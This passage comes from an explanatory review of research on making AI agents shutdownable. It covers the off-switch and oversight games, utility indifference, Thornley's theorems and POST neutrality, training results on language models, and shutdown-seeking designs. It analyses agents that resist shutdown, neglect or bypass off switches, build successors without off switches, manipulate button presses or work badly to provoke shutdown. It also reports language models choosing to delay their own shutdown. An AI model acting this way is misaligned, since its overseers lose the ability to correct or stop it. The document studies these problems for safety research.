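| Use the recipe without asking | 1.56 |
| Defer, if "either" leads to the new recipe | 1.86 |
| Defer, if "either" leads to the old recipe | −0.10 |

Deferring fails the first of the paper's two tests here, which requires its lower value to be at least as good as the alternatives, but passes the second, which requires this only of its higher value. Whether the robot defers can therefore depend on a rule for handling indecision, which neither the human's preferences nor the robot's beliefs determine.

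In the original game, the human has a single utility function. The paper extends the game to a human with competing aims, such as taste and health, that cannot be reduced to one. The results are similar, except that the robot can rank two options only when one is better for every aim. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds actions that let the robot block or cause its own shutdown.

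### Repeated oversight

Real systems make many decisions, and people cannot check them all. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a stochastic game built around an AI system that has already been trained and does not change. At each step:

1. The trained system proposes an action.
2. A controller for the AI chooses to play, which means going ahead, or to ask.
3. At the same time, the human chooses to trust or to oversee.
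4. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or switch the system off. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

A single round of the off-switch game needs only three states: the plan is pending, the robot has carried it out, or the robot is off. Unlike that game, the Oversight Game does not require the AI to be uncertain about the human's preferences. The AI in the Oversight Game can play or ask. Playing corresponds to bypassing the human in the off-switch game, because the human cannot intervene, and asking corresponds to deferring.

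Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if playing in a given state is at least as good for the AI as asking, it is also at least as good for the human.

The game must be a Markov potential game, meaning that there is a single function Φ of both players' policies such that when only one player changes its policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy.

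The other condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human's separate term does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no additional benefit from being asked.

The AI's value is Φ plus a term that stays the same when the AI switches from asking to playing, because the human's policy has not changed. So if the AI does at least as well as before, Φ has not fallen. The human's value is Φ plus a different term, which has not fallen either, so the human is no worse off.

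Both conditions hold if the AI and the human receive identical rewards, but the guarantee is then obvious. It is more informative when the human can only permit the action or shut the system down. Let q be the probability that the human oversees, and c the human's loss from being asked. Let A and H be the values that the AI and the human place on the system carrying out the action and continuing. If the AI plays instead of asking, it gains qA and the human gains qH + c. Overman and Bayati assume in this case that H is at least as large as A.

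If q is 0.5, A is 4, H is 6 and c is 0.1, the AI gains 2 and the human gains 3.1. If H is −6 instead, the AI still gains 2 but the human loses 2.9. The assumption excludes the second case, although that is when people most need an off switch.

A weaker guarantee holds if the two players' rewards consist of a shared component and private components no larger than κ per step. If the AI does at least as well by playing, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.1, this bound is 4 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.99, so even a small conflict of interest can allow a large loss over a long future.

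Overman and Bayati gave both players the same reward, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one gridworld experiment, the trained system's route passed through lava added after training. The simulated human did not know the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The players learned to reach the goal without entering the lava, and intervened in about 28 per cent of steps.

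Another experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the AI and the human. On tasks held out from training, the AI asked in 99.4 per cent of risky states and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The simulated human oversaw in 99.8 per cent of risky states and 2.7 per cent of safe ones.

These players learned when oversight was worthwhile, but the experimenters had already decided which states were risky and penalised unsafe actions there. The language models also shared a reward, so the experiment did not test an AI whose aims conflicted with the human's. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

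## Objectives designed to make an agent neutral about shutdown

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure what people want. Another approach is to change the agent's preferences so that it has no reason to resist shutdown, even if it has the wrong goal and no doubts about it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements for such an agent. It shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as a machine that does nothing.

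### Compensating the agent for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The threat doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the AI can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it has no reason to interfere.

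Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied this idea to a shutdown button. As *Human Control* describes the method, the agent has two utility functions: U_N, for its normal task, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. It also gets a compensating reward θ, so its total utility is

- U_N if the button stays unpressed
- U_S + θ if somebody presses it, where θ = E[U_N | unpressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

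The compensation, θ, equals the difference between the utility the agent expects from continuing and the utility it expects from shutting down, so the agent expects neither to gain nor to lose from a button press. After the press, the agent can no longer change θ, so it does best by shutting down, which maximises U_S.

In the earlier off-switch calculation, compensation worked only if the designer matched the reward for being off almost exactly to the reward for running. Here the agent calculates the amount from its own estimates. At γ = 0.9, a robot that earns 1 per step and receives full compensation on entering OFF has a value of

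V = 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − p)V + pV] = 10

Disabling the switch still wastes a step, so disabling it is worth 9. The robot leaves the switch alone for any probability p of a press.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

Because p has dropped out of the calculation, the robot behaves as if nobody will ever press the switch. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that such an agent has no incentive to keep itself able to respond to a shutdown command. If a wire to the switch comes loose and reattaching it takes a step, making the repair is worth 9 and carrying on is worth 10, so the robot leaves the switch broken.

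The same reasoning applies to successors, so if a helper without an off switch is quicker to build than one with a switch, the robot builds the one without. Carey found that a simple version of utility indifference fails in this way, and *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that Soares and colleagues proved their own designs do not ensure that new subsystems obey the button. Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* therefore says the agent should not just be indifferent to the switch but want to preserve it, even if the agent can rewrite itself.

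An indifferent agent also plans badly when shutdown is likely. Suppose p is 0.5 and the robot can either earn 1 per step or earn nothing for five steps and 2 per step afterwards. Because the robot ignores the switch, it values the slow plan at 11.8 and the steady one at 10, and chooses the slow plan. But it has only a 3 per cent chance of still running when that plan starts to yield rewards. The owner can expect about 0.07 from the slow plan, compared with 1.82 from the steady one.

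Soares and colleagues call another fault "managing the news". Suppose that a coin toss will make the robot's work worth either 10 or 0, and that the rule for θ uses averages taken before the toss. If button presses are unrelated to the coin, the robot expects 5. If the robot arranges for someone to press the button whenever the coin lands badly, the button stays unpressed only when the work is worth 10. The compensation then rises to 10, so the robot expects 10 whichever way the coin lands. This gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown, the kind of incentive the compensation was supposed to remove. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had met all their requirements and that the problem remained "wide-open".

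### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's 2024 paper explains why the problem is hard. It proves that, to be sure an agent will leave the shutdown button alone, a designer has to make the agent violate at least one of several ordinary assumptions about preferences.

The **First Theorem** is the result described earlier: an agent with even a slight preference about whether somebody presses the button will raise or lower the chance of a press accordingly. Besides transitive preferences, backward induction and indifference to having interfered with the button, it assumes that:

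- the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available
- moving probability between outcomes it values equally makes no difference to it
- it prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of that outcome.

The **Second Theorem** suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about when they shut down. It keeps the assumptions about transitivity and available options, and adds completeness, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must prefer anything it likes better than X to Y too. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts for a given length of run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in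 at most 6 of them, so it has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

The **Third Theorem** addresses the hope that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown because it would have to give up too much utility. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available, and that the agent considers two histories equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. Under these assumptions, for every trade between earlier and later utility that the agent would make, it would also give up some earlier utility to prevent or cause a later shutdown.

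For example, suppose that the agent would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and does not mind whether it shuts down at step 2 or idles for that step and shuts down at step 3. Then:

1. It prefers finding 0 facts and then 101 to finding 50 and then 0.
2. It is indifferent between finding 50 and then 0 and finding 50 and shutting down at once.
3. So it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent shutdown at step 2.

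More patient agents will sacrifice more, much as far-sighted robots disabled the off switch at a lower risk of shutdown than short-sighted ones did. A designer could make the agent impatient, but this would also make it less useful.

Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would violate one of the First Theorem's assumptions, but Thornley doubts that anyone could verify that the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead the person who would press it or create copies that ignore it. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak when the agent has unusually much to gain. Utility indifference also avoids the theorems, by making the agent's preferences depend on the available options. Thornley instead proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences.

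### Agents that do not rank runs of different lengths

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent prefers a trajectory with five facts to one with three if both end at the same step, but it has no preference between trajectories that end at different steps. Given a simple choice between trajectories of different lengths, it picks at random.

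This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference, which disappears as soon as one option improves. A POST agent that has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts also has no preference between that short run and a long run with five. The Second Theorem doesn't apply to this agent because its preferences are incomplete.

Thornley answers the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown at random by arguing that a competent agent outside a laboratory is never certain when shutdown will come. Each of its actions leaves some probability of every length, so it is always choosing between lotteries. Thornley illustrates a further principle about these choices with an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the customer's flavour. A customer who has no preference among the flavours will not bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST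 agent will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

Suppose that an agent wants only paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown:

| Choice | Total if shutdown comes after one step | Total if it comes after two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

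An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the totals within each column and allows shutdown, because doing so always yields one more paperclip. Likewise, in the off-switch calculation, disabling the switch means one less step of work no matter when shutdown comes, so a neutral robot leaves the switch alone.

Thornley proves from further assumptions that when neither option is better at every trajectory length, the agent compares them by adding up each one's expected utilities across the lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. The agent therefore behaves like a person who is certain they cannot change when they will die, and it can still make long-term investments.

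The guarantee requires that resisting leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. One exception is an agent that happens to build a factory on top of the off switch, though it would be blocking the switch by accident. A more troubling exception is an agent that would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it would expect to make 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a very feeble attempt would be even better evidence. The agent would therefore make only a token effort, which might raise its chance of surviving from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

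Neutral agents can also "manage the news", for instance by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if things turn out well. They might also build other agents that resist shutdown on their behalf. Thornley expects exact copies to be neutral too, and thinks people could more easily notice an agent training a non-neutral successor.

### Training for neutrality

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The agent attempts the same task many times and chooses the length of each attempt. Its reward is its score divided by the best possible score for that length, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as it repeats the length. The agent does best by varying the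 length and performing well at each one.

In the gridworlds, agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward function always chose the same episode length in a given world. The new agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of how randomly they chose the length, where 1 is a fair coin toss. In worlds they had not seen, they collected 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the ordinary agents.

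The language models had to choose when they would shut down and how well to do a task such as summarising a legal case. Cullen and colleagues then asked them a new kind of question, in which they could spend effort to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, this lowered the score of the summary from 3 to 1 if shutdown came early and from 9 to 7 if it came late, but raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would always decline. Cullen and colleagues reran these experiments in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly driven their earlier results. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often each model paid to influence shutdown:

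| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Ordinary, small gain | Neutrality, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The last two columns cover questions where influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. Training moved every model toward neutrality, and two of them fell below 50 per cent, which added randomness alone would not explain. But all four still paid to delay shutdown in most of the main questions, so none was close to neutral. The models were also answering written questions about imagined shutdowns, which is very different from having a real opportunity to resist.

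### Whether the theorems show that shutdown is hard to secure

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026) questions whether Thornley's theorems support the claim that people could not switch off an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. The First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, and an agent may prefer to continue in general but still prefer to stop when asked.

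Thorstad adds a stage to the model in which a person can request shutdown before the agent chooses. The request changes the agent's beliefs, because people are more likely to make one when something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10, shutdown at 5 and a disaster at −100. If a request raises its estimate of the chance of disaster from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, the value of continuing falls from 9.9 to −1, and the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes also has a reason not to interfere with the shutdown button after a request, so it no longer satisfies the assumption that interference makes no difference in itself.

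Both replies require an agent that cares at least somewhat about people. An agent that wants only paperclips may learn from the request that people are in danger and still value continuing at 10. Thornley designed POST for agents like this, whose training has given them the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that an agent might not always do what people want, but argues that assuming it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe is a much larger step. The theorems do not show how likely such an agent is, so they cannot by themselves show that catastrophic shutdown failures are hard to prevent.

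### Making shutdown the goal

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down and having it do useful work as a means to that goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a similar idea, in which the AI's primary goal is shutdown and it helps people if it can't achieve that goal.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which restrict its access to the outside world. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and between them is a simple button that shuts the AI down. Any ability that would make the AI dangerous should also let it reach the button. For instance, if unrestricted internet access would be dangerous, visiting a particular website could open the inner sandbox. If the danger is manipulation, the AI could escape the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about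 what people are thinking, as long as these are easier than manipulating a real person. An AI that is too weak to leave the inner sandbox does its work, and one that is capable enough to be dangerous gets out and shuts itself down.

An AI whose reward favors being off may have a reason to misbehave. In the earlier example, the robot's owner pressed the switch with probability 0.1 after each step of bad work and never after good work. If the robot receives −1 for every step it runs and 0 once it is OFF, then at γ = 0.9 good work has a value of −10 and bad work −5.26, so the robot works badly to get its owner to press the switch. An easily accessible button removes this motive only if the AI can reach it.

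Conitzer discusses other ways the goal could go wrong. The AI might destroy the world to shut itself down. It might first build other powerful systems to make sure it stays off, or delay while it rearranges the world to make its plan more reliable. Designers can tell it to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else, but that is hard to specify precisely. If its goal is only to press the button, it might find a way to do so without shutting down.

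Conitzer also sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI under this scheme. It needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI whose abilities lie between the two before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

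The conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, but Conitzer considers them strong. The last assumption is doubtful for reasons that have little to do with the AI, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off might strengthen the inner sandbox.

### Giving shutdown priority over everything else

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) combines several of these ideas. As in the off-switch game, the robot must be uncertain about what people want. It must also allow for people's preferences being incomplete. Someone forced to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will interpret this as irrationality and trust the person less.

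If the robot's utility is the sum of a value for its task and a separate value for its shutdown status, it will prefer either to stay on or to be off, regardless of what people ask. The value of shutdown therefore has to depend on the instruction. Even then, any finite penalty for disobeying is too small if the task is valuable enough, just as no fixed penalty C deterred every far-sighted robot from disabling its switch.

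Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough repetitions of a small gain eventually exceed any large one. The paper drops this property and uses lexicographic utilities. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of coffee can compensate for disobedience. The paper acknowledges that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

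### What each objective costs in usefulness

An example from Thornley shows how differently these agents would behave. An AI earns money for its user. It can work, which earns $1 now with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal, which earns $2 now with a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Extending the example to the other objectives gives:

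| Objective | Work | Steal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected money | $100 | $3 | work |
| Utility indifference | 101 | 102 | steal |
| Neutrality about length | $1 or $101 | $2 or $102 | steal |
| Shut down as soon as possible | 1% chance | 99% chance | steal |
| Obey shutdown first, then maximise money | obeys, $100 | obeys, $3 | work |

The indifferent agent steals because it is fully compensated for the $100 it will probably never earn, while the neutral agent steals because it gains a dollar however long it runs. Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a real drawback, but considers it limited because people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss.

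Neutral agents are also less useful when people would like them to run for longer. Thorstad calls this a "safety tax". Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 on average. Both agents would get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each result only with the best possible result for the chosen length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

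A shutdown-seeking AI might waste time looking for a way to trigger its own shutdown, although Conitzer thinks designers can arrange for it to give up quickly. The scheme also deliberately limits how useful the AI can be, because an AI capable enough to reach its shutdown button does no work. If it found a way to shut itself down only after years of service, people who had come to depend on it could be seriously harmed.

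Giving obedience absolute priority doesn't hurt task performance in the example because the agent is certain to obey under both options, but real actions rarely offer that certainty. If one plan has a 99.99 per cent chance of obeying a future instruction and another has 99.991 per cent, a strictly lexicographic agent chooses the second, however much worse it is for the task. Almost anything a robot does could slightly change its chance of obeying, so such a robot might spend all its time checking its off switch. A designer could tell it to ignore differences below some threshold, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept for the sake of the task.
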